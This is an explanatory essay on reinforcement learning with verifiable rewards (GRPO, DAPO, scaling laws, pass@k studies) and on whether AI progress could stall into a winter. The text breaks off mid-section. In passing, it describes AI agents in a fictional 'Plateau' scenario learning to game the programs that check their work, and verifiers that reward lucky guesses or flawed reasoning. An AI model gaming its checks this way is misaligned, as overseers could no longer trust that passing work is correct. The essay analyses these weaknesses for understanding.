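# Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and whether AI progress could stall, bring an AI winter and wait for a new method

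## What does it mean to say that language-model progress could stall?

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Developers train it first on an enormous body of text and then further to give useful and correct answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of the past decade's advances to larger training runs, and a growing share of the recent ones to what developers do after the initial training. Much of that later work is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the kind of attempt that succeeded more likely.

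Some observers expect that RLVR will stop yielding much progress, that larger models will not make up the difference, and that investors will withdraw. An AI winter would follow, with funding and interest falling for years, as happened in the 1970s and late 1980s. Progress would resume only once somebody found a different method. Each of these predictions depends on how much training improves models and what it costs, so the mechanics of training come first.

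### How developers train a language model

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A model stores what it has learned in its parameters, billions of numbers that training changes little by little. During pretraining, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token in a passage, and an algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. Repeating this over trillions of tokens takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to Bengio and colleagues. Researchers measure this computation in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, and the largest training runs have probably used more than 10^26.

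The result is a base model, which contains a great deal of knowledge but only continues text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions. Developers therefore fine-tune it on examples of good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own answers and training raises the probability of those that earn a reward.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, and a second model learns to predict their preferences and assigns the rewards. RLVR instead rewards answers that pass an automatic check. Lambert illustrates the difference in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* with two requests. An explanation of opportunity cost has no single correct wording, so a person or a model has to judge its clarity and helpfulness. The sum of all primes below 20 is 77, and a line of code can check whether the model's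 answer matches. OpenAI's o1 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 were the first models trained successfully with RLVR, and the rest of the industry soon followed.

Models with this training usually write out a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer. Every extra token takes computation, so the gains depend partly on inference compute, the computation a company uses each time the finished model answers. The company can use more of it by letting the model reason for longer or generate several answers to the same question. It pays for inference with every question, whereas it pays for pretraining and reinforcement learning once per model.

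### What a larger training run buys

Researchers judge pretraining by its loss, a number that is low when the model gave high probability to the tokens that actually came next. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to the results. Such a formula, relating performance to size, data or compute, is a scaling law. Theirs remains in wide use, as *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) notes:

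L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the lowest possible loss, which is above zero because even an ideal predictor often can't be certain of the next token. The middle term is the penalty for limited model size, and the last term is the penalty for limited training data. These penalties shrink as powers of N and D respectively, but never reach zero.

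Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, discovered that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. They reconstructed much of the data from a chart and obtained:

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their results by building Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The corrected formula gives it a size penalty of about 0.081 and a data penalty of about 0.075, which leaves it 0.157 above the floor. Halving both penalties would halve that gap. This takes about 7.3 times the parameters, because 2^(1/0.3478) is 7.3, and about 6.7 times the tokens. Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, so it has to grow by a factor of about 49. Each further halving multiplies compute by about 49 again.

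| | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Loss above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 0.157 |
| After one halving | 510 billion | 9.3 trillion | 2.9 × 10^25 | 0.078 |
| After two halvings | 3.8 trillion | 62 trillion | 1.4 × 10^27 | 0.039 |
| After three halvings | 28 trillion | 410 trillion | 6.8 × 10^28 | 0.020 |

The lower rows illustrate the formula and are not forecasts, because they reach far beyond the models used to fit it, the largest of which had little more than 16 billion parameters. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) expresses the same relation in terms of compute alone, as a floor plus a·C^(−b), where C is compute. With the corrected Chinchilla numbers, b is about 0.18, so each tenfold increase in compute removes roughly a third of the remaining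 gap above the floor, and each gain is smaller than the last.

Steady progress, in the sense of closing the same fraction of the gap every year, therefore requires multiplying the compute budget by the same factor every year. The industry has managed this so far. At the fivefold annual growth in training compute that Bengio and colleagues report, a factor of 49 takes about two and a half years. Better chips offset only part of the cost. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, OECD, 2026) cites a 2.8-fold yearly rise in the cost of frontier training compute from 2015 to 2024. At that pace, a run that costs $500 million, the current figure in Bengio and colleagues, would cost about $11 billion three years later.

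Estimates of how quickly the compute requirement grows depend on how the curves are fitted. The original estimates put the floor on loss at 1.69 and imply that halving the gap between a model's loss and that floor takes about 88 times the compute. Refits in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) put the floor at 1.89 to 1.91, and their exponents imply a factor closer to 33. The curves therefore can't establish exactly how much room for improvement is left, but in every fit each further halving multiplies the compute required.

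The formula also describes one training recipe, and recipes improve. Chinchilla, for example, used the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher across a wide range of tests because Hoffmann and colleagues had worked out that model size and data should grow together. The corrected fit supports that advice, with an optimum of around 20 tokens per parameter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that this ratio barely changes with the compute budget because the two exponents, α and β, are almost equal. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of two to six each year. Better algorithms can therefore supply part of any factor of 49, without more spending.

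Loss also differs from capability. Hobbs and colleagues point out that scaling laws are trends in past data and don't guarantee that a lower loss will be useful to anyone. But particular abilities sometimes appear abruptly while the loss declines smoothly. Diminishing returns are not a sign of trouble by themselves, because the same formula held in the years when language models improved fastest, and budgets grew quickly enough then to hide the diminishing returns.

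### Stopping, slowing and running out of money

People use "slowdown" for three different events. One is that capabilities stop rising. Hobbs and colleagues call this scenario "Progress Stalls". In it, the best systems of 2030 closely resemble those of 2025, though companies keep refining them and building them into products. They compare this to passenger aircraft, whose speed climbed from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots because drag made flying faster impractical.

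Capabilities may also keep rising, but more slowly. Antibiotic discovery slowed in this way after a burst from the 1940s to the 1960s, once the easy finds were gone. For AI, Hobbs and colleagues assume that each doubling in the length of task a system can complete takes 30% longer than the one before. If task length doubled every seven months, it would grow about 380-fold in five years. If the first doubling took seven months and each later one took 30% longer than the last, the fifth would take about 20 months, and task length would grow about 30-fold in five years. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* sorts its scenarios by whether progress has slowed, continued or taken off, and has no separate category for a complete stop.

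For this hypothesis, a stall is a large and lasting fall in the rate of progress at the frontier. The extreme case is a plateau, with no progress at all. It would also be a stall if systems kept improving but each doubling took 30% longer than the one before, because within five years a doubling would take nearly three times as long as at the start.

The remaining event is a sharp and lasting cut in spending by investors and companies, which can happen while the technology is still improving. Bengio and colleagues warn that companies may spend less on scaling if it fails to produce revenue. Further gains would then depend more on better algorithms. Progress may not slow immediately. One commenter on Nesov's essay guesses that if growth in compute slowed greatly by 2029, the effect on AI progress would become obvious only around 2031 or 2032, because researchers would still be learning to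 use the machines they already had.

A technical plateau also doesn't have to drive investors away. Hobbs and colleagues explicitly allow for a stall that coincides with high investment and broad public acceptance. Airlines kept buying aircraft after aircraft speeds stopped rising. A company whose useful model has stopped improving may still have plenty of customers, and may need more chips to serve them.

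### The hypothesis in four links

The claim that AI is heading for a stall, a winter and then a new method needs all of the following:

1. The gains from RLVR run out, so that further reinforcement learning adds little ability.
2. Pretraining cannot make up for it, whether because larger models improve too little, cost too much or run short of text.
3. Money leaves, and stays away for years.
4. A different method later restarts progress, one that replaces pretraining on text followed by reinforcement learning and does not merely extend it.

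The first step in the argument, that RLVR's gains will run out, is new. *The Prospect of an AI Winter*, a forum post from shortly after ChatGPT's release, named a limit to scaling, chronic failure to generalise and a shortage of good data as likely causes of a winter, but judged a winter not very likely. RLVR has since given developers another way to turn compute into ability, so a sceptic now has to explain why both routes would fail. They may well fail in different ways. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that more pretraining improved models at everything, "more or less uniformly". Gains from reasoning training appear to generalise less well, according to Hobbs and colleagues. RLVR could therefore keep improving models at mathematics and programming after it had stopped improving them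 at much else, and whether its gains had "run out" would depend on which tasks one counted.

Few writers defend the whole chain. The think tank CFG's *Advanced AI possible futures* includes a fictional "Plateau" scenario that covers the first three links. In it, AI agents learn to game the programs that check their work, data runs short and American investment stalls. In Nesov's scenario, limits on RLVR and text coincide around 2029 with funding no longer being able to grow at its present pace. This is a much weaker condition than a collapse in funding. In *A Bear Case* (2025), Thane Ruthenis expects none of the known methods to reach artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, but declines to predict a plateau in pretraining. Someone can think current methods will fall short of that goal and still expect years of useful improvement from them.

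People disagree about the fourth and final link in a different way. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, supposes that scaling stops producing gains. It predicts a few months of confusion while the leading companies try proposals they already have, until one works and scaling resumes. On this view, a new method arrives because investors have not withdrawn their money, so the fourth link could hold without the third.

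The hypothesis requires every link to hold, so it is less probable than any single link unless the others are certain to follow. Suppose, purely for illustration, that RLVR's gains have a 50% chance of running out, and that each of the three later links has a 50% chance of holding if the earlier ones have held. The whole hypothesis then has a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6%. At 80% for each link, it would be about 41%. Each probability has to assume that the earlier links have held, because the links influence one another. For example, investors are more likely to leave if both RLVR and pretraining have disappointed.

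Someone can doubt the full chain and still worry about parts of it. In the even-chance illustration, RLVR runs out and pretraining fails to compensate in 25% of cases, four times as often as the full chain occurs. A winter could also begin while the training methods were still working well, if revenue disappointed investors.

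## How does reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards work?

RLVR is a loop that a developer's software runs thousands of times. One pass goes like this:

1. The software draws a task, such as a competition problem with a known answer.
2. The current model generates a group of complete attempts, or rollouts. It picks each token at random according to the probabilities it assigns, so the rollouts differ.
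3. A verifier, which is a program that decides whether an attempt is correct, gives each rollout a reward, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure.
4. The software converts each reward into an advantage, a number that is positive if the rollout did better than the group's average and negative if it did worse.
5. An optimisation algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, making the tokens in rollouts with positive advantages more probable and those in the others less probable.

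The next pass starts from the adjusted model. In practice, each pass covers many tasks at once. This loop provides no worked solutions, so the model has to produce a correct answer at least occasionally before there is anything to reinforce.

### From a reward to an update

A reward of 1 or 0 doesn't indicate how to change billions of parameters. Researchers bridge the gap with the policy gradient, a method that goes back to work by Ronald Williams in 1992. The "policy" is simply the model, seen as a rule for choosing what to write. Let π(o | q) be the probability that the model answers question q with output o, and let r(o) be the reward for that output. The aim is to raise J, the average reward over everything the model might write. The direction in which to move the parameters so that J rises fastest is

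∇J = E[ r(o) · ∇ log π(o | q) ]

Here E means an average over outputs sampled from the model, and ∇ log π(o | q) is the change in the parameters that makes output o more probable. The software samples some outputs, computes the change that would make each one more probable, and adds up these changes, weighted by reward. The formula uses only the verifier's score, so the verifier can be any program that outputs a number.

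This estimate is noisy, because it depends on which successes happened to turn up, and failures contribute nothing to it. Subtracting a baseline b, roughly the reward to expect on that question, helps with both problems:

∇J = E[ (r(o) − b) · ∇ log π(o | q) ]

Subtracting the baseline b from the reward r(o) gives the advantage. The subtraction doesn't change the average of the gradient estimate, because probabilities sum to 1 and no update can make every output more probable at once. But the estimate varies less, and training on a failed output now makes that output less probable.

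*DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes ordinary fine-tuning using the same scheme. Fine-tuning gives every token of an example a weight of 1, whereas in reinforcement learning the weight depends on the reward and can be negative.

### GRPO and a worked example

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older standard algorithm, gets the baseline from a second model, called a value model, which is trained to predict the eventual reward from each point in an unfinished answer. The value model is usually about as large as the model it helps train, so it takes a lot of memory and computation. The reward is also hard to predict. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that a model writing a long chain of thought may later revise or contradict what it wrote at the start, so a partial answer is a poor guide to the final reward.

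Shao and colleagues dropped the value model and used the average reward of the group. Their algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), gives rollout i the advantage

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose a model attempts a problem 8 times and succeeds twice, for a mean reward of 0.25. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the standard deviation for right-or-wrong rewards as the square root of mean × (1 − mean), which here is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct attempt therefore gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The eight values sum to zero, but each success carries three times the weight of each failure because successes were rarer.

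| Correct rollouts out of 8 | Advantage of each correct rollout | Advantage of each wrong rollout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, so training reinforces a pointless detour in a correct solution and discourages the good lines in an attempt that went wrong only in its last line. These errors average out only over many rollouts, because useful steps appear more often in successes than in failures. Shao and colleagues also tried rewarding individual reasoning steps, but that requires another model to judge them.

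The full quantity that GRPO maximises is

J = E[ (1/G) Σ_i (1/|o_i|) Σ_t { min( ρ·A_i, clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A_i ) − β·D } ]

G is the number of rollouts in the group, |o_i| is the length of rollout i in tokens, and the inner sum runs over those tokens. The other symbols help keep training from changing the model too much.

The probability ratio ρ is a token's probability under the current parameters divided by its probability under the parameters that generated the rollout. Generating rollouts is slow, so developers like to use each batch for several updates. DeepSeek, for example, generated 8,192 rollouts at a time and split them into 16 smaller batches, updating the model after each. By the last of these, the parameters had changed slightly from those that generated the rollouts, and the ratio corrects for the difference.

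Clipping removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set proportion, ε. If ε is 0.2 and a token's probability started at 10%, the objective stops improving once the probability rises above 12% when the advantage is positive, or falls below 8% when the advantage is negative.

D is an optional penalty that estimates how far the model has drifted from a reference model, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The reference is usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning, and β sets the penalty's weight. Developers have lowered this weight over time. Shao and colleagues set β to 0.04. DeepSeek later used 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps. *DAPO* (2025), a recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, omits the penalty on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length will inevitably drift far from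 its starting point.

GRPO's main advantage over PPO is that it needs fewer computing resources. In DeepSeek's comparison on mathematics problems, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at a common default setting, but nearly caught up after the researchers tuned it.

### When a group teaches nothing

If all 8 rollouts fail or all 8 succeed, every reward equals the group's mean, so every advantage is zero. (Strictly, the formula then divides zero by zero, so implementations such as the one in *AgentMath* (2025) add a small constant to the denominator.) Such a group doesn't change the model, apart from the effect of any drift penalty, although the developer has paid for all the rollouts.

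How often a group of rollouts contains both successes and failures depends on the difficulty of the task. If the model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, a group of G rollouts contains both with probability 1 − p^G − (1−p)^G.

| Success rate per attempt | Useful groups of 8 | Useful groups of 16 | Useful groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 10% or 90% | 57% | 81% | 99.9% |
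| 1% or 99% | 7.7% | 15% | 47% |
| 0.1% or 99.9% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6.2% |

If a model solves a task once in 1,000 tries, a group of 8 rollouts is useful less than 1% of the time. On average, the software has to generate about 125 groups, or 1,000 rollouts, to get one the model can learn from. Larger groups don't help much, since a group of 64 is useful about eight times as often but takes eight times as many rollouts. At 10,000 tokens per rollout, getting one useful group would take about 10 million tokens.

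The model also stops learning from a problem once it always solves it. Until then, developers can train on the same problem many times, because each pass produces new rollouts. Lambert notes that RLVR sometimes passes over the same data hundreds or thousands of times. *DAPO* reports that the number of problems with only correct rollouts kept growing during training. DeepSeek saw something similar on MATH, a set of competition problems graded by difficulty. Its model soon reached 90–95% accuracy on the easier levels and stayed there, while accuracy on the hardest level rose from about 55% to 90%.

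A fixed set of tasks therefore becomes less useful as training continues, which is one way the gains from RLVR could end. But training can also make harder tasks more useful. If training on some problems raises the success rate on a harder one from 0.1% to 1%, the harder problem yields useful groups about ten times as often. Whether training can continue depends on how quickly hard tasks become useful compared with how quickly easy ones stop being useful, and on whether developers can supply new ones.

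The same arithmetic may explain why RLVR arrived when it did. Projects such as the "self-taught reasoner" had used correct answers as a training signal in 2022 and 2023, but Lambert cites several indications that reinforcement learning for reasoning became viable only with the leading models of about 2024. With a weaker base model, nearly every group of attempts at a hard problem would have contained only failures.

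### What can serve as a verifier

For mathematics, the verifier usually compares the model's final answer with the known answer. The developer instructs the model to put its final answer in a marked box, and a short rule extracts it. Equivalent answers can look different, so software sometimes has to parse the expressions before comparing them. ByteDance and Tsinghua avoided this problem by rewriting their 17,000 training questions to have whole-number answers. For instance, if the original answer had the form (a + √b)/c, the new question asked for a + b + c.

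An answer matcher doesn't check the reasoning, so a faulty derivation that reaches the right number earns the full reward. Multiple-choice questions make this problem worse because a model can guess correctly. DeepSeek's training data for R1 included 22,000 science questions with four to eight options each, so random guessing would succeed between 12.5% and 25% of the time.

For code, the verifier runs the program on inputs for which the correct output is known. Lambert's example is a function that should return the nth Fibonacci number, and one of its tests checks that the tenth is 55. The developer can require a program to pass every test or give partial credit for passing some. A program that passes may still be wrong on inputs that nobody tested, so the quality of the tests matters. DeepSeek took thousands of problems from programming-contest sites that don't publish their tests, and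 used a language model to write programs that generate tests for them. It then used correct submissions to remove invalid tests, and kept tests that caught errors in incorrect submissions.

Formal proof allows the strictest check. DeepSeek left ordinary proofs out of R1's training because it is difficult to determine whether they are correct. But if a proof is written in a formal language such as Lean or Isabelle, a proof checker can confirm mechanically that each step follows from the ones before. The developer needs only the statement of a theorem, without a known answer, and a model can't pass with a lucky guess. Somebody still has to translate the problem into the formal language accurately, or the model may prove something other than what was intended.

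Agent environments extend the scheme to tasks that take many actions. In *AgentMath*, a rollout is the whole sequence in which the model uses tools to reach an answer, and the GRPO objective stays almost the same. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) also applies GRPO to mathematics with tool calls, and a rule-based verifier scores each sequence. For software work, the environment can be a copy of a program with a known bug, and the verifier can run the program's tests after the model finishes. The policy gradient uses the probabilities of only the model's own tokens, so a rollout can include a tool's output without changing the mathematics.

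Slow evaluation is the bigger obstacle. *DeepSeek-R1* gives this as the reason R1 had only limited reinforcement learning on software engineering. The results are consistent with that explanation. R1 solved 49.2% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports, compared with 42.0% for DeepSeek's ordinary chat model, while its accuracy on competition mathematics was about double the chat model's. By December 2025, DeepSeek and Xiaomi were both describing training aimed specifically at agents, according to Lambert's survey of published recipes.

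### From DeepSeekMath to R1-Zero

GRPO is older than the name RLVR. Shao and colleagues published it in February 2024 and used it to train a model with 7 billion parameters on about 144,000 questions, with 64 rollouts per question and a limit of 1,024 tokens. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH. This was not yet RLVR, because the rewards came from a learned reward model and not from a checker.

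In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1 and showed that its accuracy rose with more computation, but kept the training recipe to itself.

Two months later, *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for the final stage in training a family of open models at the Allen Institute for AI. Lambert recalls that the team considered "ground truth rewards" but chose "verifiable" because a programming task or a precisely worded instruction can have many correct responses, and a developer only needs a way to check them. The 29,946 training tasks came from GSM8K, MATH and instructions with checkable constraints. The team used PPO, with a reward of 10 for a correct response and 0 otherwise.

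In the largest Tülu 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters, the RLVR stage raised accuracy on the MATH benchmark from 59.9% to 67.3%, but it raised the average across all tests except safety by only one point. In smaller experiments, average scores tended to fall as training moved the model further from its starting point.

DeepSeek went much further in January 2025, and *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the work that September. Its experimental model R1-Zero started from a base model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token. The researchers skipped the usual fine-tuning on human-written examples because they suspected it would restrict what the model tried. They gave one reward for a correct answer and another for putting the reasoning and the answer between the right markers. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 rollouts per question,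 for a total of about 5.3 million rollouts over 10,400 steps.

The main test was the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common of several answers to each question raised accuracy to 86.7%.

Some of those problems may have been in the pretraining text, which runs to July 2024. DeepSeek removed passages that matched test questions but acknowledges that it could not catch paraphrases. On a Chinese mathematics olympiad held after July 2024, R1-Zero scored 88.1%, against 43.2% for DeepSeek's ordinary chat model, so leaked questions can't account for most of the improvement.

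R1-Zero's answers also grew steadily longer, reaching hundreds to thousands of tokens per problem, although the reward did not depend on length. The simplest explanation is that attempts with more working and checking succeeded more often, so training made them more common. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent as at the start, though longer answers would contain more of them anyway. "Wait" was almost absent early on and surged after step 8,000. Part of the growth also depended on the researchers raising the length limit from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, when both length and accuracy jumped.

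The run took 512 chips about 198 hours, which DeepSeek prices at $202,000, not counting the base model.

R1-Zero was awkward to use. It mixed Chinese and English in one chain of thought and was often hard to read. To make R1, the model it offered to the public, DeepSeek added several stages:

- fine-tuning on a few thousand readable examples of reasoning
- reinforcement learning with an extra reward for keeping to one language
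- fine-tuning on about 800,000 further examples, most of them correct answers that an earlier version of the model had generated
- a last round of reinforcement learning that combined verifiers with learned models of human preference

The extra training stages hardly changed R1's performance in mathematics. It scored 79.8% on AIME, about two points more than R1-Zero. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's replies to general requests, R1 scored 87.6%, up from 24.7% for R1-Zero. Most of the improvement in mathematics had come from training with verifiers, and other kinds of training made the model pleasant to use.

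### What later recipes repaired

Other researchers found R1's results hard to reproduce. The ByteDance and Tsinghua team behind *DAPO* applied plain GRPO to Qwen2.5-32B, an open base model with 32 billion parameters, and reached 30% on AIME 2024. DeepSeek had reached 47% from the same base. The team then added changes one at a time:

| Recipe (each row adds to the one above) | AIME 2024 accuracy |
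|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30% |
| Ignore rollouts cut off at the length limit | 36% |
| Allow larger increases in probability | 38% |
| Penalise excessive length gradually | 41% |
| Give every token equal weight | 42% |
| Discard groups that are all correct or all wrong | 50% |

Two of these changes concern the length limit. Plain GRPO treated a rollout that hit the limit as a failure even if its reasoning had been sound, which gave misleading training signals.

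Clipping caused a subtler problem. With ε at 0.2, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2% before clipping removes the incentive to raise it further, while a token already at 90% can keep rising without reaching the limit. Favoured tokens therefore became more likely while unusual ones stayed rare, and the rollouts in some groups became nearly identical. The team raised the upper limit to 0.28 and kept the lower one at 0.2. DeepSeek had used a much looser limit. A later revision of *DeepSeek-R1* gives ε as 10 for R1's first round of reinforcement learning, and warns that a low value can cut off learning for many tokens. Missing details like this probably explain some of the trouble others had.

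Giving every token equal weight addresses a problem with the factor 1/|o_i| in the GRPO objective. This factor divides a rollout's total weight by its length, so each token in a long, rambling failure gets only a tiny penalty. As a result, the team saw answers grow longer and fill with repetition and gibberish. Growing length can therefore be a by-product of the averaging rule, but this probably doesn't explain all of the growth in R1-Zero, where accuracy rose alongside length.

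The largest gain, 8 points, came from discarding groups in which every rollout had the same outcome and sampling more tasks until the batch was full. The gain credited to each change may depend on the order in which the team made them. The final recipe beat DeepSeek's 47% in half as many training steps. Each step requires more rollouts, but the team found that training still reached a given accuracy sooner, because the few longest rollouts take up most of the generation time. All this evidence comes from one base model and one mathematics contest.

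Another variant, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), also corrects for length and removes the division by the standard deviation. *What Broke & Why* (2026) calls this division a difficulty bias because it magnifies advantages most in groups where nearly all answers succeed or nearly all fail. It multiplies advantages by about 3 in a group with one success in eight, and by 2 in a group with four. The evenly split group still has a larger total effect on the model, but the division narrows the gap.

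Even after these repairs, the baseline is too high for very hard tasks, so a rare success gets less credit than it should. The model learns only from groups that contain both successes and failures, and any such group of 8 has a success rate of at least 12.5%, even if the model solves the task only once in 1,000 tries on average. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that dividing by the standard deviation rescales this error without removing it.

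Researchers in 2026 are mostly still adjusting GRPO. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) treats the main variants as different ways of handling the group's standard deviation: GRPO divides by it, Dr. GRPO leaves it out, and DAPO discards groups in which it is zero. The leading companies may not train their best models this way. Lambert lists 26 notable technical reports on reasoning models from 2025, none of them from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Developers released the model with 24 of the reports, but all or most of the training data with only 10. Public evidence about the limits of RLVR therefore comes largely from open models, and the leading companies may have solved problems that the open recipes still have, or run into others they haven't disclosed.

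## Does the training create new abilities or make existing ones more reliable?

A model has to solve a problem at least once before RLVR can make the solution more likely. RLVR may therefore only do elicitation, which means making a model reliably use an ability it already has. In that case, gains would stop once the trained model solved on its first attempt nearly everything the base model could solve in many attempts, and would resume only when the developer had a better base model. The first two links of the hypothesis would then be closely tied, because if base models stopped improving, gains from RLVR would eventually stop too. If training instead builds abilities that the base model lacked, the model can learn to solve problems that the base model could not, and RLVR could keep producing gains for longer without larger models.

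### How researchers measure a ceiling

Accuracy rises whether training creates new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable, so researchers try to tell the two apart by giving a model many attempts at each problem. Pass@k is the share of problems that the model solves in at least one of k attempts, so pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. When k is large, pass@k estimates the share of problems that the model can solve at all, which researchers call its coverage.

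Making exactly k attempts gives a noisy estimate. The usual method is to generate a larger number of attempts, n, count the correct ones, c, and calculate for each problem

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures. If a model makes four attempts and one succeeds, there are six possible pairs of attempts, and three of them contain no success, so the estimate of pass@2 is 50%. This estimator is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average. Treating the observed success rate of 25% as exact would give 1 − 0.75², or 44%, and this shortcut is too low on average.

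Suppose a base model solves each problem in a set 5% of the time. After training, it solves half of the problems 80% of the time and never solves the other half.

| Attempts per problem (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 40% |
| 4 | 19% | 50% |
| 10 | 40% | 50% |
| 14 | 51% | 50% |
| 100 | 99% | 50% |

The curves cross at 14 attempts. The trained model is the better choice for somebody who wants one good answer, because it is eight times as accurate. But it can no longer solve half of the problems, and further training on them would not help because every attempt would fail.

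Pass@k is informative only for realistic numbers of attempts, because even random text would contain a correct solution given astronomically many.

### Where the curves cross

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and problems that include images. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, and versions of these models that other teams had trained with RLVR. The six mathematics benchmarks ranged from grade-school word problems to AIME 2024. The researchers sampled up to 1,024 attempts per problem.

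The trained models led when given only a few attempts per problem, but the base models overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of technical problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. Two models with especially strong results on AIME 2024, one of them trained with the DAPO recipe, also lost their lead as the number of attempts grew. The pattern also held for programming and visual problems, although the starting models there had already had some fine-tuning.

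The 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems at least once. The trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. Yue and colleagues also measured, for only two problems, how likely the base model was to give the trained model's answers. It was about as likely to give them as its own typical answers.

They then trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems and followed its progress:

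| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After step 150, accuracy on the training problems rose by another 16 points, but accuracy on new problems rose by only 3 and coverage fell. A model memorising a small training set would be expected to show this pattern, so a larger and more varied set might have delayed the decline in coverage. The choice of algorithm mattered less. Yue and colleagues tried six, and at the checkpoints they compared, three had higher coverage on the new problems than the base model, by at most 0.6 points.

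Even if training can't raise accuracy above the base model's coverage, these models were far below that limit. The base model could solve 69% of the new problems in 256 attempts, but none of the six algorithms raised pass@1 above about 28%. A better method of eliciting those solutions could more than double pass@1 without creating any new ability.

Distillation trains a model on the written reasoning of a stronger one. Unlike the models trained with RLVR, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1's answers had higher coverage than its base model at every k tested. The network was therefore able to learn more than it had through RLVR. Yue and colleagues attribute the difference to RLVR's limited exploration. The model samples from what pretraining has made likely, and the space of possible texts is so large that attempts far from this are mostly nonsense and earn no reward.

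### A thousand examples and random rewards

If a model already has the abilities, a small amount of training might bring them out. Muennighoff and colleagues tried this in *s1* (2025), fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 problems with reasoning traces, and it became strong at competition mathematics. A thousand examples are surely too few to teach a model most of the mathematics it needs for that. However, the traces came from a stronger model, so this was distillation, which can add abilities as well as bring out existing ones.

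Experiments with deliberately useless rewards seem to support the point more strongly. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty verifiers, describes a study that trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. Accuracy on MATH-500, a subset of the MATH benchmark, rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. A random reward contains no information about mathematics, so the 21.4-point gain must have come from the model, the algorithm or the test.

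The effect of random rewards depends heavily on the model. They did little for Llama and OLMo2 models or made them worse, and even Qwen's gains largely vanished on AIME 2025. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) replicated the contrast between Qwen and Llama, and found only marginal gains in a version of Qwen already fine-tuned to follow instructions. It also notes that the Qwen base model's starting score was probably too low because the test used a prompt format the model handled badly, so some of the improvement may be the model getting used to the format.

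Researchers disagree about the rest:

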